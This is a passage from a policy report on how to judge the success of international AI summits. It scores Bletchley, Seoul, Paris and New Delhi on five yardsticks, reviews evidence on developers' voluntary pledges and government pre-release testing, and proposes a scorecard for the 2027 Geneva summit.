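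A second objection is that a small group has limited reach. A few governments can regulate the training of the largest models, but people can misuse those models anywhere, and an incident warning system would miss whatever happens in countries outside it. Wider membership can also reveal problems that a small group overlooks. Companies did not promise to improve testing in neglected languages until the first summit held in the global South.

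Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment takes the opposite view. He told Perrigo that advanced AI development is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, that other countries have little leverage, and that "you don't really need much of the rest of the world". Figures from the UN's scientific panel support his claim about concentration. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

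Leicht's argument is strong for rules on how companies train models but weak for rules on how people use them. An evaluator can therefore judge inclusion in a training rule by the share of leading developers or computing power the signatories account for, and inclusion in a rule on use or incidents by the share of countries and people covered. New Delhi's endorsers hold at least 90% of that computing power, but their declaration contains no training rule to which the figure could apply.

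## Measuring whether AI developers changed their behaviour

The fifth and last yardstick is whether AI developers build, test or release their models differently after the summit. A summit can do well on the other four and still fail on this one, which is the failure that matters most to people who worry about severe risks. This yardstick is also the hardest to apply, because most of the evidence stays inside the companies.

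### Four levels of evidence

A company can sign a pledge, publish a policy based on it, follow that policy when it releases a real model, and give something up because of it. Each step usually burdens the company more than the one before, and outsiders can see less of it.

| Level | Public evidence | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Official lists | Why the company signed |
| Publishes a policy | The document and its later versions | Whether staff use it |
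| Follows it in a real release | The developer's safety report on the model, statements by government testers | Tests the developer left out, and what it changed after testing |
| Gives something up | A delayed, restricted or cancelled release | The company's real reasons, and what it would have done without the policy |

The first two levels are quick to measure. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and 12 of them had published a framework by December 2025. To measure the third level, outsiders depend mostly on the safety reports that developers publish with their models. These reports are better evidence than a policy because each concerns a particular model, but the developer chooses which tests to describe.

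A decision to give up revenue is the most convincing evidence that a developer changed its behaviour, since companies rarely do this for show. But a developer may also hold back a model because it is unfinished, or because there are too few chips to run it for many users, and claim it did so out of caution. The evidence is strongest when the company's written policy required the decision and the decision went against its commercial interests.

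A company can also reach a later level without passing through the earlier ones. A developer that never signed anything may test its models thoroughly, so an evaluator should record all four levels for each company, including companies that stayed away.

### How companies scored on an earlier pledge

The most detailed study of what companies did after a voluntary AI pledge is about promises made to the White House rather than at a summit. In July 2023, over three months before the Bletchley summit, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments include attacking their own models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

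Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of disagreement.

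In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues report that the 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper's results section also gives 22.9% for that commitment, but the company scores it describes are consistent with an average of 17%.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score. A company got a 1 if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator, and a 0 if the researchers found no such document. A developer with excellent security could therefore score 0 because it did not publish details of its defences, which might be a reasonable choice if those details could help a thief. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything.

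Companies could also score well without doing much. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no such models, and many of those met the indicators by default. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway.

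The results are relevant to the summits because at least nine of the 16 companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which are likewise voluntary and partly vague. They suggest that an evaluator should expect large differences between companies and very little evidence on security. The results do not measure compliance with any summit pledge, because they cover different promises that the companies made to one government.

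Wang and colleagues' scores for companies that signed the White House commitments don't show what the commitments changed, because the study has no scores from before July 2023, when the first companies signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the group that signed in September averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a pledge like this, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

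### Estimating a summit's effect

An evaluator could measure change better with scores from more than one date. Suppose 30% of the companies that later signed a pledge followed some safety practice before the summit and 70% did afterwards, while the share among similar companies that did not sign rose from 20% to 45%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
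| Non-signers | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Gap between them | 10 points | 25 points | +15 points |

Comparing the signers before and after gives an effect of 40 points, which includes everything else that happened in the meantime. Comparing signers with non-signers after the summit gives 25 points, which includes the lead that signers already had. Economists combine the two comparisons in a method called difference-in-differences:

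**Effect = (change among signers) − (change among non-signers) = 40 − 25 = 15 points**

This estimate depends mainly on the assumption that, without the summit, the signers would have followed the same trend as the non-signers and risen by 25 points, to 55%. Nobody can observe whether they would have. If companies tend to sign when they are already improving, the signers might have risen by 35 points anyway, in which case the true effect would be 5 points.

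The estimated effect also depends on whether the evaluator compares changes in percentage points or growth factors. The signers' rate grew by a factor of 2.33 and the non-signers' by a factor of 2.25. If the signers' rate would otherwise have grown by the same factor as the non-signers', it would have reached 67.5%, and the pledge would have added only 2.5 points. An evaluator can use data from several earlier dates to partly check the assumption that the two groups would have changed alike without the pledge. If they moved in parallel before the summit, the assumption is more plausible.

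The method also assumes that the summit did not affect the non-signers. Suppose they copied the practice because customers had come to expect it from everyone, and this accounts for 10 of their 25 points. The ordinary trend would then be 15 points and the effect on signers 25 points, so the estimate of 15 would be too low.

Two further assumptions often fail. The first is that no other cause, such as a law that covers only the largest developers, affected one group more than the other. The second is that companies had not started to change before the first measurement. This assumption could easily fail for Bletchley, because developers published seven policies five days before the summit. An evaluator could reduce this risk by taking the first measurement several months earlier.

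The Seoul pledge also involves very few companies. With 20 in each group, a 15-point difference would amount to only three companies, so a few doubtful scoring decisions could erase it. There are also few good comparison companies. The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine developers, only two of which did not sign the pledge, and many Chinese developers outside the Seoul list made their own commitments in December 2024. The most useful evidence probably comes from the period after May 2024 but before the EU's new duties began to affect signers and non-signers alike in August 2025. An evaluator is unlikely to get a precise estimate of the pledge's effect from this period, but anyone who credits Seoul with the whole change since 2024 should at least report what the non-signers did.

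### A warning from the chemical industry

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that American chemical manufacturers adopted in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after several accidents, especially the one at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The trade association required its roughly 180 members to adopt more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

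King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of the programme with non-members using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the programme was very successful. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. In some models, members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter model, which allowed for fixed differences between firms, showed no significant effect either way.

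King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, by drawing outside attention to companies that had not joined. If so, a comparison of the two groups would count this benefit against the programme. They also found that companies with worse records than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Such companies may join to hide behind the other members' good reputation, so a long list of signatories is not always a sign of good intentions.

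In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that this evidence was inconclusive because the strict model depended on the few plants that changed status and the production data were unreliable. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used conditions at a company's other plants to try to separate the programme's effect from the company's reasons for joining. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but it would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

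They too found no reduction in pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxic air pollution relative to their size, which would cancel more than a year of the average decline. They conclude that it is premature to rely on voluntary programmes that lack both outside certification and penalties.

The Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care in that companies choose their own risk thresholds, describe their own progress and face no formal penalty. One difference is that outside groups publicly compare the companies' safety frameworks, so a weak one is more likely to be noticed. But the care a developer takes with a model is much harder to measure than emissions, so a failure like that of Responsible Care could take longer to prove in AI.

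King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with one in the American nuclear power industry, which another scholar judged highly successful. A government regulator backed the nuclear industry's own body and could punish companies that ignored that body. In 2026 the US government started to take on a similar role in testing AI models.

### Testing models before release

Since the Bletchley summit, developers' conduct has changed most visibly in pre-release testing. Companies at the summit supported independent testing of their next models but set no deadline, and the first reports were that the British institute had poor access. In August 2024 the American institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. At the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the 16 companies in the White House study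 that got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The American institute, by then called CAISI, had now announced agreements with five of the nine companies at Bletchley, counting Google and DeepMind as one, but not with Amazon, Inflection, Meta or Mistral. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what the models can do without their usual safeguards.

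This is evidence at the third level, because companies gave real access to models. But the announcement does not name the models, describe the results or mention any release that a developer changed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found nothing serious, or found problems that developers fixed quietly or ignored.

Evidence at the fourth level also appeared in 2026, though not because of a summit. In April Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. That alarmed Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House followed on 2 June with an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up the voluntary scheme for early access of up to 30 days. The head of the National Security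 Agency decides which models the scheme covers, with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Ten days later the government used a different power, placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that at first banned their use by foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the decision but had to take the models offline. The company restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later.

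On 25 June the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. The next day OpenAI released the model to a small group, saying it did so at the government's request and describing their contacts as part of an ongoing engagement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the decision on social media with the words "Bad news". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

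Whether OpenAI had a free choice is disputed. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The group is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The dispute hardly matters for judging the summits, because the US government was the immediate reason both companies gave up some sales.

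The Bletchley summit is more likely to have contributed to the agreements of August 2024. The Biden administration announced the American institute in the week of the summit, and the agreements came nearly two years before the export controls, so fear of such controls cannot explain them. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised the White House outside testing before Bletchley, and that promise might have led to the same agreements without the summit. Bletchley's link to the agreements of May 2026 is weaker. NIST says they build on the earlier ones, but ties their terms to the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI plan. Developers have changed their behaviour a good deal, but it is uncertain how much the summit contributed, and it probably contributed less to the later changes.

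Outsiders may also find it harder to follow what happens next. The White House completed its framework for the voluntary scheme around the start of August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of 30 related records to a campaign group that had sued for them. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers could lose some of the access that companies offered them at Bletchley.

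### A weaker policy and a restricted model

An evaluator should not infer one level of evidence from another, such as a developer's conduct from its promises. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, arguing that stopping alone achieves little, but two months later it withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

The revision was a clear step back at the second level. Its effect at the third level is unknown. The old promise applied only if Anthropic judged its own safeguards inadequate, and no public evidence shows that this ever happened, so the promise may never have affected a decision. At the fourth level, the company appears to have become more careful, since it limited access to a model it could have sold widely. The restriction may have brought Anthropic publicity and lowered its risk of being blamed for an attack.

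The two decisions are compatible, because Anthropic gave up a general rule but kept the freedom to be cautious case by case. However, outsiders can hold the company to a rule the next time, which they can't do with a single cautious decision. An evaluator would have had to look at both the framework and the release to see that Anthropic restricted the release but that its old promise no longer obliges it to stop.

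Anthropic's defence, that competition prevents it from pausing, can be partly tested. If the defence is true, Anthropic should favour rules that also bind its competitors. Its support for California's SB 53 is some evidence of sincerity, but that law lets each developer write its own framework and does not require anyone to pause, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting it. Its position on a binding rule about when developers must stop would be a stronger test.

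Neither decision has a documented link to a summit, and Anthropic's signature at Seoul did not prevent the revision.

### What the New Delhi commitments could change

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments cover different behaviour, namely usage statistics and language testing. The usage pledge aims to provide evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to the Indian IT ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The participants include global companies and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

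The consultancy The Asia Group explains in *The Big Picture* that the usage findings are due by the next summit. It expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The first pledge is therefore fairly easy to check in Geneva. But publishing anything would meet it, so a company could release flattering averages while withholding figures on which jobs its customers are replacing. A better sign of changed behaviour would be data that a government could use and that the company had previously withheld.

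The language pledge could have more effect on the models. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) describe it as clear but not binding, and attribute it to years of research and advocacy. It also matters for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer barely tested. But the pledge covers only testing, so a company that finds its model unreliable in Bengali can still release it in Bangladesh without breaking the pledge.

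At the third level, an evaluator could look for test results by language in the safety reports on new models. At the fourth, they could look for a developer that delayed a launch in some country, or paid for more training data, because the results were bad. Neither commitment includes withholding a dangerous model, so an evaluator would learn little about severe risks even from perfect compliance.

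An evaluator can still measure the effect of signing properly by listing the languages in which each signatory reported tests before February 2026, doing the same for developers that did not sign, and repeating both counts before the Geneva summit. The comparison is needed because the number of languages will probably rise in both groups, since developers want customers in India and Africa whether or not they signed.

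## Combining the yardsticks into one verdict

After scoring a summit on all five yardsticks, an evaluator still has to say whether it succeeded overall. The usual methods are a weighted average, minimum thresholds and a profile. They differ mainly in how much a good result on one yardstick can make up for a bad result on another.

### A weighted average, thresholds or a profile

Suppose an evaluator scores two summits from 0 (no result found) to 4 (a strong result that has lasted).

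| | Pledges | Institutions | Norms | Inclusion | Developers | Average, equal weights | Average, inclusion at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Summit B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

With equal weights, A wins by one point. With the same scores but a weight of 0.6 on inclusion and 0.1 on each of the other yardsticks, B wins by half a point.

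A weighted average assumes a fixed exchange rate between yardsticks. Under equal weights, gaining a point for inclusion makes up for losing one on developers' behaviour. Under the second set of weights, one point for inclusion is worth six on any other yardstick, which is more than the scale's full range. Few people who say that inclusion matters most would accept that rate if they saw it written down. The average also assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same, so going from no lasting institution to a weak one counts as much as going from a good one to an excellent one.

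It is more informative to report the weight at which the order changes. Let w be the weight on inclusion, with the other four yardsticks sharing the rest equally. A's other scores average 3 and B's average 1.25, so:

**A = 2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − w**

**B = 4w + 1.25(1 − w) = 1.25 + 2.75w**

The two are equal when w is 1.75 divided by 3.75, or about 47%. Anyone who prefers B must therefore think inclusion matters about three and a half times as much as each of the other yardsticks. Some people may well think so, and they can now defend that view openly.

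With minimum thresholds, a high score on one yardstick can't make up for a very low score on another. If an evaluator requires at least a 2 on every yardstick, A passes and B fails, however many countries B brought together. This suits someone who thinks a summit has failed if developers carry on exactly as before. But if the evaluator also requires a 3 for inclusion, A fails too. Thresholds also let a small scoring error change the verdict, since A's 2 for developers could easily have been a 1. And they treat all summits that pass as equal, unless the evaluator ranks them some other way.

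A profile lists the five scores and gives no total. Because it doesn't weigh the yardsticks against each other, people with different priorities can use the same profile. But a host can quote the summit's best score and a critic its worst. A profile can still rank some summits. If one scores at least as high as another on all five yardsticks and higher on one, it comes out ahead under any weights that count that yardstick. A and B can't be ranked this way, because each scores higher than the other on at least one yardstick.

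The profile is the best starting point for judging AI summits. Governments, unions and developers have never agreed on what the summits are for, so any single set of weights would mostly reflect the evaluator's own priorities. An evaluator who wants a threshold or an average can add it to the profile, provided they choose the rule before they see the scores.

### Profiles of the four summits

The scores below are judgements as of December 2026, based on the evidence in the earlier sections. Another evaluator could reasonably differ by a point in most cells. The word in brackets is the level of confidence.

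| Yardstick | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | 2: scientific report delivered, testing slow to start (medium) | 2: 12 of 20 companies published frameworks, six of them complete (high) | 1: few promises that anyone could check (medium) | Too early: usage findings due by Geneva |
| Institutions | 3: British institute and scientific report still active, both reliant on British money (high) | 2: network still active, with a narrower job (medium) | 2: Current AI and a sustainability coalition, with little evidence of results (low) | 1: Trusted AI Commons, so far unproven (low) |
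| Norms and agendas | 2: leaders took up severe risks, later hosts gave them less room (low) | 3: probable influence on the EU Code and the Paris Call (medium) | 2: moved the agenda away from safety (medium) | 1: moved it towards development, too recent to trace further (low) |
| Inclusion | 2: US and China both signed, few places for affected groups (medium) | 1: same guest list, China outside the leaders' session (medium) | 2: over 100 countries came, 29 helped prepare (medium) | 3: 89 countries and a Southern agenda, few commitments (medium) |
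| Developers | 2: plausible link to the 2024 testing agreements (low) | 1: little sign of change beyond the frameworks (low) | 0: no new targets (medium) | Too early |

A summit with hardly any checkable promises scores at most 1 for pledges, because otherwise a host could avoid a low score by promising nothing. The norms row measures how much a summit changed norms in either direction, so someone who wanted stronger safety norms would count Paris's score of 2 against the summit.

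With equal weights, Bletchley averages 2.2, Seoul 1.8 and Paris 1.4, but these averages are less precise than they look. Bletchley's lead over Seoul disappears if two scores are off by one point each, and two of Bletchley's five scores have low confidence. Seoul would also come out ahead if norms carried more than 43% of the weight and the other yardsticks split the rest equally.

The comparison between Bletchley and Paris is a little firmer, because Bletchley scores at least as high on every yardstick. But this result depends heavily on Paris's score of 2 for inclusion. Attendance alone might justify a 3. However, UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of drafts from the two Swiss government departments preparing the Geneva summit, says that industrialised countries dominated Paris and that, apart from India, few representatives of the global South came.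 The UN's telecommunications agency viewed Paris more favourably. If Paris deserves a 3, it overtakes Bletchley once inclusion carries more than half the weight.

New Delhi has no average because two of its cells are empty. Entering zeros would give it 1.0, below Paris, while entering two 4s would give it 2.6, above Bletchley. Anyone who ranks New Delhi against the other summits today is mostly guessing how well companies will have kept their pledges by June 2027.

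### Five common errors

Each of these errors leaves a trace that a reader can look for in somebody else's verdict.

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one result under two yardsticks | The same document or body is the reason for two scores | Seoul's frameworks as a kept pledge and again as changed behaviour |
| Crediting the summit with what was already under way | The work began before the summit, or those who stayed away changed just as much | The seven safety policies that came out five days before Bletchley |
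| Judging too early | All the evidence dates from the closing day or before | A "milestone" declaration, on the strength of its signatures |
| Letting the host pick the test | The goals first appear with the results, or holding the event is enough to meet them | Bletchley's aim of showcasing AI for good |
| Treating announced money as delivered | The figure has no payer, period or date of payment | Over $200 billion of expected investment at New Delhi |

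An evaluator can double count in good faith, because one result can matter in several ways. Suppose an evaluator gives Seoul a 3 for pledges, a 3 for norms and a 3 for developers, all because companies published frameworks. With equal weights, publication then adds 1.8 to the average, instead of the 0.6 it would add if counted in one row. The profiles above avoid this by counting publication under pledges, and counting under norms only what other governments and bodies later did with the idea. This is the main reason Seoul scores 1 on developers.

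The Swiss preparations show how to report funding well. Officials had to raise about CHF 2 million beyond what their own two departments contributed. In a draft from around December 2025, they reported promises of CHF 2.5 million from sponsors and other partners, but separated the CHF 1.75 million in contracts or written confirmations from the CHF 750,000 promised only orally. The written commitments alone would not have covered the gap. On 28 January 2026 the government announced that it had secured the funding, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). More partners may have signed by then, but the announcement did not show how much was still promised only orally.

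### What Switzerland wants from Geneva

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre. An evaluator can avoid most of the errors above by writing the tests now, before anyone knows the results. The host's own aims are the natural starting point, although the Swiss government has stated several versions of them.

UVEK, the department for environment, transport, energy and communications, and EDA, the foreign ministry, gave five aims in their draft of June 2025:

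- to present Switzerland as a strong place for AI research and business;
- to act as a bridge-builder between rival powers;
- to strengthen Geneva as a home for international organisations;
- to promote AI as a public good that serves international law;
- to encourage Swiss companies, especially small ones, to use AI.

The aims concerning Swiss research, Geneva's status and Swiss companies are mainly about what the host would gain.

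The Swiss Federal Council published its official aims for the summit on 12 August 2026 in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that outlast the summit. When it first announced its plans in June 2025, the Council also hoped to highlight international law and fundamental rights. Officials repeated that hope in June 2026, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), but the August announcement mentions neither. An evaluator who judges the summit against Switzerland's aims should therefore note the date of the version they use.

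Albert Rösti, who heads UVEK, has added his own priorities. In July 2026 he said that Switzerland would stress the participation of developing countries and governance that works in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that he also called that week for international regulation of AI within as lean a framework as possible. In a September speech quoted in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. French officials had much the same aim for the Paris summit.

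*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that Swiss national councillors from every parliamentary group have called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing. His article *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) says the government now supports a cross-party motion for greater ambition and matching funding. The government opposes a different motion, from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues, to use the summit to begin work towards a binding agreement on severe risks. It partly shares the concern about those risks, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A test about severe risks would therefore go beyond anything the host has promised,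 and a fair scorecard should say so.

### Who is preparing the summit, and with how much money

In August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its Delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations, while UVEK leads the work within the administration. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the federal communications office BAKOM, also announces a series of events and consultations before the summit, called "Road to Geneva".

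The government now expects the main event to cost about CHF 6 million. The departments' draft budget of December 2025 came to CHF 4.9 million, or CHF 5.4 million with a reserve. In the same drafts, the departments put Britain's spending on Bletchley at about CHF 43 million and France's on Paris at about CHF 11 million. Switzerland hoped to save money by inviting ministers rather than heads of government, who need far more security, and by holding the summit next to AI for Good, a yearly conference that the UN's telecommunications agency runs in Geneva.

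A summit with a small budget can still produce a good agreement. How the draft divides the money is more worrying. It sets aside CHF 85,000 for meetings of about five working groups before the summit, and CHF 575,000 for communication and visibility. These figures leave out officials' working time, so they understate the effort that goes into the content. Still, the draft funds only one in-person meeting per group. That leaves little time to negotiate a demanding text, and the departments expect the groups to produce concrete progress such as declarations or agreements.

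Sponsorship also needs scrutiny. In August the government promised that financial contributions would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Earlier draft terms offered partners who gave at least CHF 250,000 a panellist's place in a session of the official programme and two seats at a VIP dinner. The government may have changed these terms since, and a place on a panel gives a sponsor far less influence than control over a declaration would. An evaluator can still compare the final list of sponsors with the list of speakers.

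### A scorecard for Geneva

The table turns these aims into eight tests and shows which yardstick each belongs to. The thresholds are judgements, and anyone who thinks they are too high or too low should change them before the summit opens.

| Yardstick | Test | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | The summit publishes an account, party by party, of what became of the Seoul and New Delhi pledges | 22 June 2027 | Summit documents |
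| Pledges | Parties have fully kept at least two-thirds of the Geneva pledges that name a party, an action and a deadline within the year | 22 June 2028 | Parties' publications, scored separately by two people |
| Institutions | A body or project launched in Geneva has staff, has received money and has produced something that outsiders use | 22 June 2028 | Accounts, staff list and statements by users |
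| Norms and agendas | Governments agree on a mandate and a first meeting for talks on severe risks (not a Swiss promise) | 22 June 2027 | Final documents |
| Norms and agendas | At least two governments or international bodies adopt texts that cite Geneva's or copy its distinctive wording | 31 December 2028 | Official texts and drafting records |
| Inclusion | The US and China both endorse a text with at least one dated commitment | 22 June 2027 | Official list of signatories |
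| Inclusion | Governments from the global South co-chair at least two working groups, and one of them gets a change it asked for | 22 June 2027 | Membership lists and successive drafts |
| Developers | A practice pledged in Geneva spreads faster among signatories than among similar developers that did not sign | 22 June 2028, compared with reports from before April 2027 | Developers' safety reports on new models |

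If Geneva produces no pledges with a name, an action and a deadline, it fails the second test. If a pledge concerns how developers test or release their models, the evaluator should count it only in the last row, to avoid counting it twice.

The test on institutions comes from the government's own wish for results that last. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that specialists the Swiss foundation consulted in April 2026 wanted much the same thing, including practical tools that remain useful after the summit. The test involving the US and China follows from the aim of building bridges. *Genf als Bühne*, an interview published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), presents Switzerland as a fair mediator between the large power blocs. The US and China already endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so their signatures on another text that merely takes note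 of things would add little. The test therefore requires a dated commitment.

None of the tests uses attendance. The departments expect more than 10,000 people during the summit week, but AI for Good attracts over 5,000 in an ordinary year, and many of them would be in Geneva anyway. The draft budget provides lunches for only about 2,200 people at the main event. The tests also leave out investment in Switzerland, because it measures only what the host gained.

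Four of the eight tests can be answered on the closing day, and the rest take at least another year. An evaluator can publish a partial verdict on 22 June 2027 but should leave the other cells empty, as they are for New Delhi now. The later tests have fixed dates because a deadline tied to the 2028 summit, which Swissinfo reports the United Arab Emirates will host, would move if the summit did.

The scorecard also needs an estimate of what would happen without the summit. In spring 2027, an evaluator could ask an expert panel how likely each result would be if Switzerland cancelled the event. Because the panel would answer before the summit, it could not adjust its estimates to fit the outcome.

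Somebody then has to keep the record for at least eighteen months, and the host will have moved on by then. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies, has offered to do part of this work. *Building Momentum*, which it wrote the week after New Delhi, promises to track progress on past and future summit commitments. The group's ties to the companies could help it get information that others cannot, but they also give it a reason to be lenient. A second assessor with no such ties should therefore also score the pledges and the test on developers, and publish any disagreements alongside the scores.
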